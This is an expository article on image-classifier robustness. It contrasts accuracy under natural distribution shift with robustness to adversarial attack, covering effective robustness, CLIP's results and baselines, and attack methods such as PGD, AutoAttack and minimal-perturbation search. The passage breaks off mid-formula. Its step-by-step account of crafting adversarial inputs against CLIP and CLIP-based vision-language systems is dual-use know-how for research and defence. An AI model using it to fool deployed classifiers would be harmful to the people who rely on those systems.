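# Robustness to distribution shift and robustness to attack: why gains in one are mistaken for gains in the other

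## Two meanings of robustness, and the model that made them easy to confuse

In machine learning, robustness is a model's ability to keep giving right answers when its inputs differ from the ones it learned from. Researchers measure it in two ways. They can collect new inputs of a different kind and count how many the model gets right. Or they can let an attacker look for a small change to each input that makes the model fail, and count the inputs for which the attacker doesn't find one. Both results are called "robustness", but a model can do well on the first measure while scoring close to zero on the second. Most of the vocabulary comes from image classification.

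An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a name from a list. It receives the picture as a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for the amounts of red, green and blue, usually whole numbers from 0 to 255. Developers start with a neural network, which is a long chain of simple calculations with millions of adjustable numbers called weights. A training procedure then uses labelled pictures to adjust the weights until the network's answers mostly match the labels, so nobody has to write rules for what a panda looks like.

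The usual source of labelled pictures is ImageNet. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how its makers queried several image search engines for each object name, translated the queries into other languages to get more variety, and paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to vote on whether each picture showed the object. The collection had about 14 million pictures by 2014, but most research uses the subset from a yearly competition, which has 1,000 classes (120 of them dog breeds), 1,281,167 training pictures, 50,000 validation pictures and 100,000 test pictures. The organisers found only five labelling mistakes when they checked 1,500 test pictures by hand.

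The organisers don't release the test labels, so researchers mostly test on the 50,000 validation pictures. A model's clean accuracy is the share of these unaltered pictures that it names correctly. The same search-and-vote procedure produced both the validation and the training pictures, so clean accuracy measures how well a model does on new pictures like those it was trained on.

### CLIP and zero-shot classification

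In January 2021 OpenAI published CLIP (Contrastive Language–Image Pre-training), a model that had learned without ImageNet's labels. It learned instead from hundreds of millions of pairs of pictures and accompanying text from the internet. According to OpenAI's announcement post, *CLIP*, the model had to pick out the text that belonged to a given picture from 32,768 randomly sampled snippets.

One network turns a picture into a list of numbers, called its encoding, and a second network turns a piece of text into a list of the same length. Training adjusts both networks so that matching pictures and texts get similar encodings and mismatched ones get dissimilar encodings, which is why the method is called contrastive.

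A model with this skill can classify pictures without further training. To tell dogs from cats, the user writes "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat". CLIP encodes both phrases and the picture, then picks the phrase whose encoding is closest to the picture's. For ImageNet, the user does the same with 1,000 class names. The wording affects the result somewhat, so in practice CLIP combines 80 phrasings for each class, as Wang, Jia and colleagues explain in *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024). Researchers call this zero-shot classification because the model has seen zero labelled examples from the task's own training set. Tested this way, CLIP matched the ImageNet accuracy of the original ResNet-50, a standard network trained on all 1.28 million labelled pictures.

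CLIP also differed from ImageNet-trained networks in scale, most obviously in its training data, which was hundreds of times larger. Scale covers model size, amount of training data and training compute (the total calculation that training takes), which often grow together but don't have to.

CLIP has stayed in use for a long time by the standards of its field. Developers of systems that handle both images and text have often reused its image encoder. *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026) gives the example of LLaVA, which connects the encoder to a language model named Vicuna. Such systems can still be attacked through the images they receive.

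### One panda, three changes

Take a photograph of a giant panda, which is one of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, and suppose that a classifier names it correctly.

The panda could also appear in a drawing instead of a photograph. *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power* (2019) introduced ImageNet-Sketch, a set of 50,000 black-and-white pictures, 50 for each class, including pandas. The researchers searched Google Images for "sketch of" followed by the class name and removed irrelevant results by hand. People easily recognize most such drawings. AlexNet, a well-known network from 2012, classified 12% of the sketches correctly, compared with 56.5% of ordinary ImageNet photographs as reported in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019). AlexNet would therefore probably misclassify a sketch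 of the panda.

One can also keep the photograph and add random noise. Hendrycks and Dietterich built a test set for this too, ImageNet-C, which applies 15 kinds of damage, such as noise, blur, snow, fog and JPEG compression, to the validation photographs at five levels of severity. Their Gaussian noise moves each pixel value up or down by a random amount, so the panda comes out speckled, like a grainy picture taken in poor light.

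These two cases illustrate a distinction from *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020). A distribution shift is a change in the kind of data a model receives. The shift is natural if the new test set contains only unmodified pictures, such as new photographs, sketches or video frames, and synthetic if someone altered existing pictures to make the test set. The distinction is a little blurry in practice. When Google returned fewer than 50 usable sketches for a class, the makers of ImageNet-Sketch added flipped and rotated copies of the ones they had.

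The third change adds a calculated pattern to the original photograph. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy did this to fool GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier of the time. For every number in the picture, they computed whether raising or lowering it slightly would increase the network's error, then moved it in that direction. They moved every number by the same tiny amount, which corresponded to the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record. The picture was of a panda and still looks exactly the same, but the network classified the altered version as a gibbon, according to the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017).

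Goodfellow and colleagues use a simple linear classifier, which multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the results, to explain why such a small change can succeed when random noise of the same size usually does nothing. If there are $n$ inputs, the weights have average size $m$, and an attacker moves every input by $\epsilon$ in the direction its weight favours, the total changes by $\epsilon m n$. A small colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 input numbers, so imperceptible changes to each one can add up to a large change in the total. Random noise raises the total at some inputs and lowers it at others, so its effects mostly cancel and the expected change is zero. Deep networks are more complicated. Goodfellow and colleagues hypothesised that they are close enough to linear for the same reasoning to explain their failures, but other researchers have since proposed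 other explanations.

The contrast between random and computed changes does not depend on that hypothesis. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), which introduced the term "adversarial examples", showed this contrast with handwritten digits whose pixel values run from 0 to 1. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, but the network still classified 51% of the samples correctly. Computed changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to 0%.

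An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has chosen or altered to make a particular model err. Taori and colleagues count such inputs as a kind of synthetic shift, which is reasonable because both involve altered pixels. Here, "synthetic shift" means only alterations made without regard to the model under test. That includes the sketch and the speckled photograph, which are the same for every model, but not the panda image that GoogLeNet classified as a gibbon, which was calculated using GoogLeNet's own weights.

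### The two definitions

Let $f$ be a classifier, $x$ a picture and $y$ its correct label. Write $\mathbf{1}\{f(x)=y\}$ for a quantity that is 1 when the classifier is right and 0 when it is wrong. Let $P$ be the distribution that ordinary test pictures come from and $Q$ some other distribution, for example sketches. Accuracy under shift is

$$A_Q(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\big[\mathbf{1}\{f(x)=y\}\big],$$

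the expected share of right answers on pictures drawn from $Q$. Clean accuracy is the same thing with $P$ in place of $Q$. Robust accuracy is

$$R_\epsilon(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\mathbf{1}\{f(x+\delta)=y\}\Big],$$

where $\delta$ is the change the attacker adds and $\epsilon$ is the largest size it may have. The minimum is 1 only if the classifier stays right under every allowed change. A panda photograph that survives all but one of a trillion possible changes scores 0.

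This second formula is closely related to one in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017), which takes the worst loss within the allowed changes to each input and averages it over the data. If the loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, this average is one minus robust accuracy.

Robust accuracy, often called a "worst-case" measure, takes the worst case only over the attacker's changes and then averages over pictures. A robust accuracy of 70% means that for 30% of ordinary pictures, the model is already wrong or some allowed change makes it wrong. A model with this score could still fail on every picture of a panda. The score also doesn't directly measure performance on sketches, because the pictures still come from $P$.

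The order of the minimum and the probability matters. Hendrycks and Dietterich contrast average-case robustness with worst-case robustness, which they write with the minimum on the outside, $\min_{\delta}\mathbb{P}(f(x+\delta)=y)$. Read literally, this makes the attacker pick one change and apply it to every photograph. Suppose there are two photographs and two allowed changes, each of which fools the model on a different photograph. An attacker who must use the same change on both can lower accuracy only to 50%, while one who can choose a change for each photograph can lower it to 0%. Robust accuracy is defined against the second kind of attacker.

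A figure for robust accuracy is meaningless without a threat model, which states what kind of attacker is assumed. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) divides the threat model into the attacker's goals (any error at all, or one specific wrong answer), knowledge (the model's full workings, or only its replies to queries) and capabilities. In image work, the capability is usually the perturbation budget, the $\epsilon$ in the formula. Under the most common measure of size, a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker move every pixel value by up to eight steps out of 255. Small budgets are more a research convenience than a description of real attackers. Somebody disguising a malicious program, for example, doesn't care how much of the file changes as long as it still runs.

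The two quantities also differ in how hard they are to measure. Researchers can estimate accuracy under shift by drawing a few thousand examples from $Q$ and computing the fraction the model gets right. Robust accuracy is harder to estimate because it contains a minimum, which random sampling can easily miss. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of catching a failure, but someone searching for one may find it directly. In practice, researchers run the best attack they have and report the remaining accuracy. Unless they can prove that no better attack exists, the true robust accuracy may be lower.

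### From one meaning to the other

Hendrycks and Dietterich wrote in 2019 that "adversarial robustness" had often become interchangeable with plain "robustness" in research papers. Two years later OpenAI announced that CLIP closed the "robustness gap" by up to 75%, where the gap was the accuracy that ImageNet models lose on other test sets. The announcement did not cover attacks, though a reader who knew the older usage could easily have thought it did. Wang and colleagues point out that robustness tests of models like CLIP often covered only natural shift. Within about a week of the announcement, Stanislav Fort reported in *Adversarial examples for the OpenAI CLIP in its zero-shot classification regime* that small computed changes to an image easily flipped CLIP's answers.

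Confusing the two kinds of robustness would be harmless if they rose together, and it is reasonable to expect that they do. Goodfellow and colleagues read adversarial examples as evidence that classifiers had not learned the true concepts behind the labels. They compared such classifiers to a Potemkin village, convincing on naturally occurring data but fake everywhere else. A model that can recognise a panda from a pencil drawing seems to have learned something closer to the concept, so if missing concepts were the cause of adversarial examples, that model should be harder to fool.

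*Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) tested versions of CLIP given extra training to resist attack, and in most cases they handled natural variation worse than ordinary CLIP. That would be odd if one underlying quality produced both kinds of robustness. Still, the result covers only one kind of extra training, and more scale might yet improve both. We therefore need a proper test of the inference that scale will bring robustness to attack because larger pretrained models are more robust to natural shift.

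## Effective robustness: accuracy on changed data beyond what ordinary accuracy predicts

Testing that inference requires a measure of robustness to natural shift. Accuracy on the shifted data does not isolate robustness, because a model can score higher there merely by being a better classifier overall. Taori and colleagues illustrate the problem with two models. One classifies 80% of the standard test pictures correctly and 75% of the shifted ones, while the other scores 90% and 76%. The second model is one point more accurate on the shifted pictures, but its accuracy drops 14 points between the two tests, compared with 5 for the first. Taori and colleagues therefore want to call the first model more robust.

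A typical paper proposed a new training method, showed that it raised accuracy on some robustness test, and concluded that it made models more robust, without accounting for changes in ordinary accuracy. Taori and colleagues found that in many cases the model's higher accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures could explain the improvement.

### The testbed and the fitted line

"Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification" evaluates 204 ImageNet models in 213 test settings, with about a billion predictions in total, to find out what accuracy on shifted data to expect from a given clean accuracy. The collection includes 78 standard models, 86 built with methods meant to make them robust, and 30 trained on far more data than ImageNet's training set contains.

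The study centres on seven natural shifts, though many of its settings are synthetic shifts or attacks. ImageNetV2 repeats ImageNet's collection procedure with new photographs. ObjectNet shows everyday objects against varied backgrounds and from odd angles. Four more shifts come from two sets of video frames, each of which also has a stricter version that counts a model as wrong if it fails on any of up to 20 similar neighbouring frames. The seventh is ImageNet-A, which consists of photographs that a ResNet-50 had misclassified. People had checked the labels in all of these sets, so an ideal classifier would lose very little accuracy between the standard test and the shifted one. Humans are about as accurate on ImageNetV2 as on the original.

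Taori and colleagues then plotted each model's accuracy on a shifted set against its clean accuracy. The standard models fell close to a straight line. For ImageNetV2, the fit had an $r^2$ of 1.00 after rounding, so clean accuracy accounted for practically all the variation between models. The $r^2$ was 0.95 for ObjectNet and for one of the video sets, and 0.83 for the other video set, whose categories match ImageNet's poorly.

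The axes of these plots are not ordinary percentages. They show the logit of each accuracy $p$,

$$\mathrm{logit}(p)=\ln\frac{p}{1-p},$$

which is the logarithm of the odds of a right answer. This stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, and it keeps the line from ever predicting an accuracy above 100%. If $\mathrm{acc}_1(f)$ is a model's accuracy on the standard test and $\mathrm{acc}_2(f)$ its accuracy on the shifted one, the line gives a baseline function $\beta$ with

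$$\mathrm{logit}(\beta(x))=w\,\mathrm{logit}(x)+b,$$

where $w$ and $b$ come from fitting the standard models only. Effective robustness is the distance between a model's actual accuracy on the shifted data and the accuracy that the line predicts for it:

$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_2(f)-\beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f)).$$

As an invented example, suppose the fitted line for a set of sketches is $\mathrm{logit}(\mathrm{acc}_2)=\mathrm{logit}(\mathrm{acc}_1)-0.6$. A model with 76% clean accuracy has a logit of about 1.15. Subtracting 0.6 leaves 0.55, which converts back to an expected accuracy of 63.5% on the sketches. If the model classifies 70% of them correctly, its effective robustness is $\rho=+6.5$ points.

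The same invented line shows that, of the two models at the start, the 80% model has the higher effective robustness. The line predicts 68.7% for that model, which scored 75%, so $\rho=+6.3$. It predicts 83.2% for the 90% model, which scored only 76%, so $\rho=-7.2$.

A high $\rho$ isn't always worth having. Suppose that a special training method changes a model that sat on the invented line, with 80% clean accuracy and 68.7% on sketches, into one with 60% and 55%. The line predicts 45.2% for a model with 60% clean accuracy, so the new model has $\rho=+9.8$. It is nevertheless worse at classifying sketches than the model it came from. Taori and colleagues therefore add a second measure, relative robustness. For a model $f'$ that an intervention has produced from a model $f$, it is

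$$\tau(f')=\mathrm{acc}_2(f')-\mathrm{acc}_2(f),$$

which is $-13.7$ points in this case. A useful intervention should make both numbers positive. Some models trained to resist attack have positive $\rho$ and negative $\tau$ on video frames, so the problem is a real one.

Before CLIP, hardly anything achieved both. Most of the special methods in the testbed gave little or no effective robustness to natural shift. Only training on larger and more varied data helped across several shifts, and its effect was uneven. On ImageNetV2, several networks trained on a billion Instagram pictures reached $\rho=1.5$ points. One network trained on 300 million pictures from a Google collection reached 1.1, but another trained on the same collection scored $-0.23$. Gains were much larger on ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes, where the best model with extra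 training data reached 29.1 points.

### What CLIP achieved, and what its makers claimed

In the CLIP paper, *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) used this framework to test their models on seven natural shifts: the five sets in the table below and two sets of video frames. They compared their best zero-shot model with a ResNet-101, a standard network trained on ImageNet. The two have the same clean accuracy, so the line predicts about the same shifted accuracy for both, and any difference between their shifted scores is roughly a difference in $\rho$.

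| Test set | ResNet-101 | Zero-shot CLIP | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (standard test) | 76.2% | 76.2% | 0 |
| ImageNetV2 | 64.3% | 70.1% | +5.8 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 25.2% | 60.2% | +35.0 |
| ObjectNet | 32.6% | 72.3% | +39.7 |
| ImageNet-R | 37.7% | 88.9% | +51.2 |
| ImageNet-A | 2.7% | 77.1% | +74.4 |

CLIP scores higher on ImageNet-R than on ImageNet, but it helps that ImageNet-R has only 200 classes to confuse. The largest difference, on ImageNet-A, exaggerates CLIP's advantage. That dataset contains only pictures that a ResNet-50 misclassified, so a closely related network like the ResNet-101 was bound to do terribly on it. But nobody selected the sketches or the ObjectNet pictures that way, and the gains of 35 to 40 points on them are far larger than any in the earlier testbed on ordinary photographs.

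The "up to 75%" in OpenAI's announcement comes from the same experiments. Radford and colleagues state that all their zero-shot models improved effective robustness by a large amount and shrank the gap by up to 75%. In the best case, a loss of 20 points would become a loss of 5, but a smaller reduction also fits the claim.

Radford and colleagues thought it reasonable to expect a zero-shot model to be more robust, since a model that has never trained on ImageNet's training set can't exploit patterns that hold only there. In its announcement, OpenAI compared ImageNet models to a student who has studied only past exam papers. But Radford and colleagues warned that the results don't prove that training on ImageNet causes the gap, which might instead come from CLIP's large and varied training data or its use of text. They added that a zero-shot model can still exploit misleading patterns that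 occur in both its training data and the test.

Radford and colleagues also kept CLIP's image encoder fixed and fitted a simple classifier on top of it, using ImageNet's labelled training pictures. Clean accuracy rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, about as much as the field had gained in three years, but average accuracy under shift fell slightly. The only shifted set with a substantial gain was ImageNetV2 (5.8 points), which copies ImageNet's collection procedure. Accuracy dropped by 4.7 points on ImageNet-R and 3.8 on ObjectNet. CLIP lost almost all of its effective robustness, because the higher clean accuracy raised its predicted accuracy under shift while its actual accuracy under shift did not improve. They wrote that they could not confidently explain why.

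Some of CLIP's advantage on the video sets comes from zero-shot classification, which lets users name the categories. The video sets use broad categories such as "person", which ImageNet lacks. An ImageNet model can only use the nearest ImageNet classes, which for "person" are baseball player, bridegroom and scuba diver. Giving CLIP the video sets' own category names raised its accuracy by 26.9 points on one set and 8.3 on the other, with no change to the network.

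### The cause of the gain

CLIP differs from a standard ImageNet model in so many ways that comparing the two can't show which difference made CLIP robust. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) examined five possible causes: the number of training pictures, the kind of pictures, the use of text in training, the use of text prompts at test time, and the contrastive training method. They left out architecture and model size because Radford and colleagues had already found that neither affected the robustness of CLIP models.

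To test the role of text, they needed one set of pictures with both class labels and natural captions. Much of ImageNet came from the photo-sharing site Flickr, so they recovered the titles, descriptions and tags that users had written for 463,622 of the training pictures. They then trained one network on these pictures using the captions, as CLIP does, and another using the labels, as is usual. Both fell on roughly the same line, and neither came close to the robustness of OpenAI's CLIP. Starting from that model's text encoder, which had already learned from 400 million captions, improved accuracy but added no effective robustness.

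Fang and colleagues also tried the reverse, keeping CLIP-like pictures and removing nearly all the text. A CLIP model trained on YFCC-15M, a set of about 15 million captioned Flickr pictures, reached 37.9% on ImageNet and an average of 19.9% on the shifted sets. They then trained another network on the pictures alone, followed by training on class labels from a crude rule that labelled a picture "church", for example, if the word appeared in its caption. The rule gave usable labels for only 11% of the pictures, but the resulting model still scored 35.7% on ImageNet and 18.8% on the shifted sets, with about the same effective robustness as the CLIP model.

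Prompt wording didn't explain the robustness either. Over a hundred variations changed accuracy, and a few raised $\rho$, but only by making the model less accurate. Mixing a model's answers with random guesses has the same effect, because guessing is equally bad on every test and so its accuracy doesn't fall under shift. Contrastive training on ImageNet pictures alone also gave little or no effective robustness. Fang and colleagues concluded that the kind of pictures in the training set explains almost all of CLIP's robustness. Text helps indirectly, because developers who can use captions don't need anyone to label the pictures and can gather a much more varied collection.

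The number of pictures is the possible cause that matters most for arguments about scale. For this, Fang and colleagues relied on earlier experiments by Taori and colleagues, who had trained networks on random subsets of ImageNet, down to one thirty-second of the full set. Accuracy fell as the subsets shrank, but the networks stayed on the same line, so $\rho$ didn't change. Fang and colleagues take this to rule out training-set size as a cause. That seems a little too strong, because all the subsets were smaller than ImageNet, while CLIP's training set was about 300 times larger than ImageNet. Taori and colleagues themselves raised the possibility that more data starts to improve robustness only when accuracy on the original test is nearly saturated.

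Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, provide evidence at larger sizes and ask what about the training pictures helps. Perhaps varied photographs teach a model to recognise things well enough to cope with drawings too, or perhaps CLIP does well on sketches because it has seen many of them. OpenAI hasn't released CLIP's training data, so they used LAION, a public collection of captioned pictures from the web. They labelled 19,000 of its pictures by hand and trained classifiers to separate natural images, mostly photographs, from renditions such as drawings, paintings and clip art. At least 7.9% of the roughly 200 million pictures in their deduplicated version of LAION were renditions. The corresponding figure for ImageNet's training set was 0.4%.

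LAION-Natural contains 57 million natural images and almost no renditions. A CLIP model trained on it from scratch scored 36.9% on test sets of natural images, nearly the same as the 37.6% scored by a model trained on 57 million random LAION pictures. On test sets of renditions, the LAION-Natural model scored 22.0% and the other model 40.7%. Replacing 13 million of the natural images in LAION-Natural with renditions brought the score on renditions back up to 40.5%.

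The model trained without renditions kept its full gain in effective robustness on shifts between kinds of natural image, such as ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet, but lost much of it on sketches and other renditions. The relative loss was similar for training sets of 4 million to 57 million images, so adding more photographs didn't make up for the missing renditions. Mayilvahanan and colleagues do find that a model trained on many photographs needs fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions. But adding a few renditions raises that accuracy more than adding a much larger number of photographs.

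This helps explain the 35-point gain on ImageNet-Sketch. Sketches are a new kind of picture for a network trained on ImageNet, but probably not for CLIP. An earlier study had removed near-copies of test pictures from the training data and found that CLIP still did well, but about 11 million other renditions remained. CLIP can do worse on less familiar material. According to OpenAI's announcement, zero-shot CLIP correctly classified only 88% of the handwritten digits in a standard test set, compared with 99.75% for people.

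### The choice of baseline

CLIP may have trained on the kinds of pictures that the shifted tests contain, and Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) argue in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* that ImageNet accuracy is not a fair basis for predicting its scores on those tests. A model has an advantage on test pictures from the same source as its training pictures, so models trained on ImageNet have an advantage over CLIP models on the ImageNet test. CLIP's clean accuracy is therefore low for a model of its ability. The line then predicts a low score under shift, and an ordinary score looks like effective robustness.

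Shi and colleagues showed that changing the baseline test can change which models appear more robust. With ImageNet as the baseline, CLIP models trained on YFCC-15M mostly lay above the line for ImageNet models on ImageNetV2. The researchers then held out some YFCC pictures, labelled them automatically from their captions, and used them as the baseline instead. The ImageNet models now appeared more robust, although the models and the shifted pictures were the same as before.

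Their remedy is to predict shifted accuracy from both standard tests at once. If $x$ is a model's accuracy on ImageNet and $y$ its accuracy on held-out pictures from the other training source, the baseline becomes

$$\mathrm{logit}(\beta(x,y))=w_x\,\mathrm{logit}(x)+w_y\,\mathrm{logit}(y)+b,$$

which is a plane instead of a line. To fit it, they trained about a hundred models for each comparison, some on ImageNet, some on YFCC or LAION, and some on mixtures. They also tried the fitted plane on models from OpenCLIP, a public collection of CLIP models, which they had not used in the fitting. The table gives the average effective robustness over ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet.

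| CLIP models | $\rho$ with ImageNet alone as baseline | $\rho$ with both standard tests |
|---|---|---|
| Trained by Shi and colleagues on YFCC | 2.59 | 0.77 |
| Trained by Shi and colleagues on LAION | 5.96 | 0.00 |
| OpenCLIP, trained on YFCC | 5.98 | 1.26 |
| OpenCLIP, trained on LAION | 22.59 | 1.30 |

The plane also predicts much better than the line. In the comparison between ImageNet and LAION models, the plane accounts for 98% of the variation in accuracy on ImageNet-R, while the line accounts for only 22%. Some individual gains remain. On ImageNet-R, the LAION-trained OpenCLIP models still score 7.5 points above the plane's prediction, down from 39.8 points above the line's. Shi and colleagues conclude that zero-shot CLIP models are not effectively more robust than standard classifiers.

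Their method requires pictures from each model's training source, so it can't directly assess OpenAI's original CLIP, whose training data are private. It also assumes that the two standard tests resemble each other more than either resembles the shifted sets. This is doubtful for LAION, because a held-out sample of it probably includes some drawings. A model's score on that sample would then partly measure the skill that ImageNet-Sketch is supposed to test.

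Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues (2023) respond briefly to this critique in *Interpreting CLIP*. They accept that no model stands out once the baseline includes a second training source. They still use the ImageNet baseline to study what robust models have learned, because under it most zero-shot CLIP models are clearly more robust than the alternatives. They also report a simpler measure, the fraction of its ImageNet accuracy that a model retains on the shifted sets, and zero-shot CLIP does best on that too. But this fraction is also measured relative to ImageNet accuracy, so it doesn't really answer Shi and colleagues.

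The two baselines suit different purposes. Someone who has to classify sketches should care that CLIP gets 60% of them right and a ResNet-101 only 25%, whichever baseline is used. The results from Shi and colleagues are more relevant to whether large-scale pretraining makes models better at handling unfamiliar kinds of input. Those results and the ones from LAION-Natural suggest that much of the gain comes from including more kinds of input in the training data.

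### What a high effective robustness establishes

With either baseline, $\rho$ depends only on average accuracies over fixed sets of pictures. A high value shows that a model's average accuracy is higher than its clean accuracy predicts on particular datasets, which no attacker chose with that model in mind. It doesn't show what happens when somebody alters the pictures. Two models that give identical answers on every test picture have the same $\rho$, even if an imperceptible change to any picture defeats one of them and no such change defeats the other.

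The stricter video tests come closest to an exception, because they mark a model wrong if it fails on any frame in a group of neighbouring frames. But each group has only about 20 frames, filmed without regard to any model, whereas an attacker can choose from an enormous number of altered pictures.

Taori and colleagues tested whether effective robustness and resistance to attack go together in practice by attacking the models in their testbed with small perturbation budgets, at most 2/255 per pixel value in one type of attack. Among the models with special training or extra data, the correlation between robustness to these attacks and effective robustness on ImageNetV2 was $-0.05$. On ObjectNet and the two basic video sets, it ranged from $-0.26$ to 0.36. These models all predate CLIP, so the correlations could differ for larger models. Radford and colleagues listed susceptibility to adversarial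 attacks among CLIP's limitations in the slides for their 2021 conference talk, which also presented the results on natural shift.

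## Adversarial robustness: accuracy when an attacker searches for the input

Robust accuracy takes more work to measure than effective robustness, because researchers have to look for a change to each picture that makes the model misclassify it. For a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels and a budget of 4/255, the number of permitted changes has more than 140,000 digits. Nobody can try them all, so researchers run a search on each picture and count how many pictures the model still classifies correctly.

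### Projected gradient descent

The most widely used search is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry and colleagues popularized in the 2017 paper that contains their worst-case formula. The attacker knows the model's weights and the picture's correct label, and tries to increase the loss, a number that measures how wrong the model is. For CLIP, the attacker turns the similarities between the picture and the class phrases into probabilities. The loss is then usually $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct class. It is about 0.1 when $p$ is 90% and 4.6 when $p$ is 1%.

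The search has four steps:

1. Start near the original picture, usually by adding a small random amount to every pixel value.
2. Compute, for every pixel value, whether raising it slightly would raise or lower the loss.
3. Move every value one small step in the direction that raises the loss.
4. If a value has left the permitted range, return it to the nearest edge of that range. Then go back to step 2.

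In symbols, one round is

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\big(x^{t}+\gamma\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^{t},y))\big),$$

where $L$ is the loss, $\nabla_x L$ is the gradient (the list of slopes from step 2), $\gamma$ is the step size and $\Pi$ is the return to the permitted range, which mathematicians call a projection. The method climbs, despite its name. "Descent" comes from training, where the same kind of calculation lowers the loss.

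*ATAC* (Su and Balogh, 2025) uses typical settings for CLIP, with a budget of 4/255, ten steps of 1/255 and a random start. A pixel value of 120 may therefore end up anywhere from 116 to 124. If the random start puts it at 122 and its slope is positive, two steps take it to 124, a third takes it to 125, and the projection puts it back to 124. The other 150,000 or so values are moving at the same time, which can change the slope for this one. If the slope turns negative, the next step takes the value down to 123.

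Goodfellow and colleagues altered the panda image in a single step, without recalculating the slopes of the loss. One step is enough if the loss keeps rising in the same direction, as it does for a linear classifier, but it can work poorly if the slopes change along the way.

### Why measured robust accuracy is an upper bound

Anyone can confirm an error that PGD finds by running the model on the altered picture. But a harmful change may still exist even if PGD fails to find one. The search only climbs from where it started, so it can get stuck on a low peak of the loss while a higher one lies elsewhere in the permitted range. The gradient also gives it little guidance where the loss is nearly flat.

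Write $\delta_a(x)$ for the change that an attack $a$ finds for picture $x$. If the attack stays within the budget, then

$$R_\epsilon(f)\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[\mathbf{1}\{f(x+\delta_a(x))=y\}\big].$$

Papers usually report the right-hand side as robust accuracy. The true value can be lower but not higher. If a model still classifies 400 of 1,000 pictures correctly under PGD, and a second attack fools it on 150 of those, the measured robust accuracy drops from 40% to 25%.

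Testing more pictures improves an estimate of accuracy under shift, but with a weak attack it only gives a more precise estimate of how often that attack fails. Models are also hard to rank because their scores depend on the attack. If one model scores 40% and another 25%, the first may be more robust, or the attack's search may have worked less well on it.

Some papers instead report the attack success rate, which is the share of the model's correct predictions that the attack turns into errors. If clean accuracy is 80% and robust accuracy is 20%, the attack success rate is 60/80, or 75%. A better attack can only lower robust accuracy, so the measured rate is a lower bound on the success rate of the strongest possible attack.

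### AutoAttack

A researcher who runs PGD with too few steps or an unsuitable step size will overestimate robust accuracy. Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein published AutoAttack in 2020 to make this less likely. It combines several different attacks that need no manual tuning, and an image counts toward robust accuracy only if none of them succeeds.

The larger version that Su and Balogh used contains six attacks. Two are forms of PGD that set their own step size and try to raise different losses. A third seeks the smallest change that causes an error. Two more are targeted versions, which push the picture towards a particular wrong class rather than just away from the right one. The last, Square, makes random changes to square patches and keeps those that help. It uses only the model's outputs, so it can succeed when the gradients are useless to PGD.

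Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor as Probe*, tested several defences of CLIP with ordinary PGD and then with AutoAttack's targeted form of PGD. On six datasets of general objects, at a budget of 4/255, switching to the targeted attack reduced accuracy from 22.6% to 2.7% with the Anti-Adversary defence and from 14.7% to 0.6% with TTC.

The same attack can give different results, however. Malik, Aremu and colleagues (2026), in *ReACT-CLIP*, measured 23.56% for TTC under AutoAttack at the same budget. They used a different version of CLIP and a partly different set of nine datasets, so the two figures are not directly comparable, but the gap is a reason not to treat "robust under AutoAttack" as a fixed standard.

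### The smallest change that causes an error

Robust accuracy fixes a budget and asks how many pictures survive. Researchers can also take each picture and ask how large a change the attacker needs:

$$r_f(x)=\min\{\|\delta\| : f(x+\delta)\neq y\}.$$

Robust accuracy at budget $\epsilon$ is the share of pictures for which $r_f(x)$, the size of the smallest change that makes the model misclassify the picture, is greater than $\epsilon$. A picture that the model already misclassifies has $r_f(x)=0$. If we know $r_f(x)$ for every picture, we can calculate robust accuracy at any budget. For example, if three pictures have values of 0.5/255, 2/255 and 6/255, robust accuracy is 67% at a budget of 1/255, 33% at 4/255 and zero at 8/255.

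An average of these distances can mislead. If the third picture needed 60/255 instead of 6/255, the average would rise from about 2.8/255 to 20.8/255, but the model would be no safer against an attacker with a budget of 4/255. Su and Balogh describe the Carlini–Wagner attack as seeking minimal changes that cause a confident error, but it may find a change of 3/255 when one of 1/255 exists, so the distance it finds is an upper bound on the smallest change too.

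By definition, robust accuracy cannot be higher than clean accuracy, because the attacker can leave the picture unchanged. It also cannot rise as the attacker's budget grows, because a larger budget allows every change that a smaller one does. If measurements break either rule by more than chance would explain, the attack has missed some of the model's errors.

### Adaptive attacks

Testing a defence adds a complication. Let $f$ be plain CLIP and $g$ be CLIP with a defence added. Suppose researchers run PGD against $f$, save the altered pictures and count how many of them $g$ classifies correctly. They have measured

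$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[\mathbf{1}\{g(x+\delta_f(x))=y\}\big],$$

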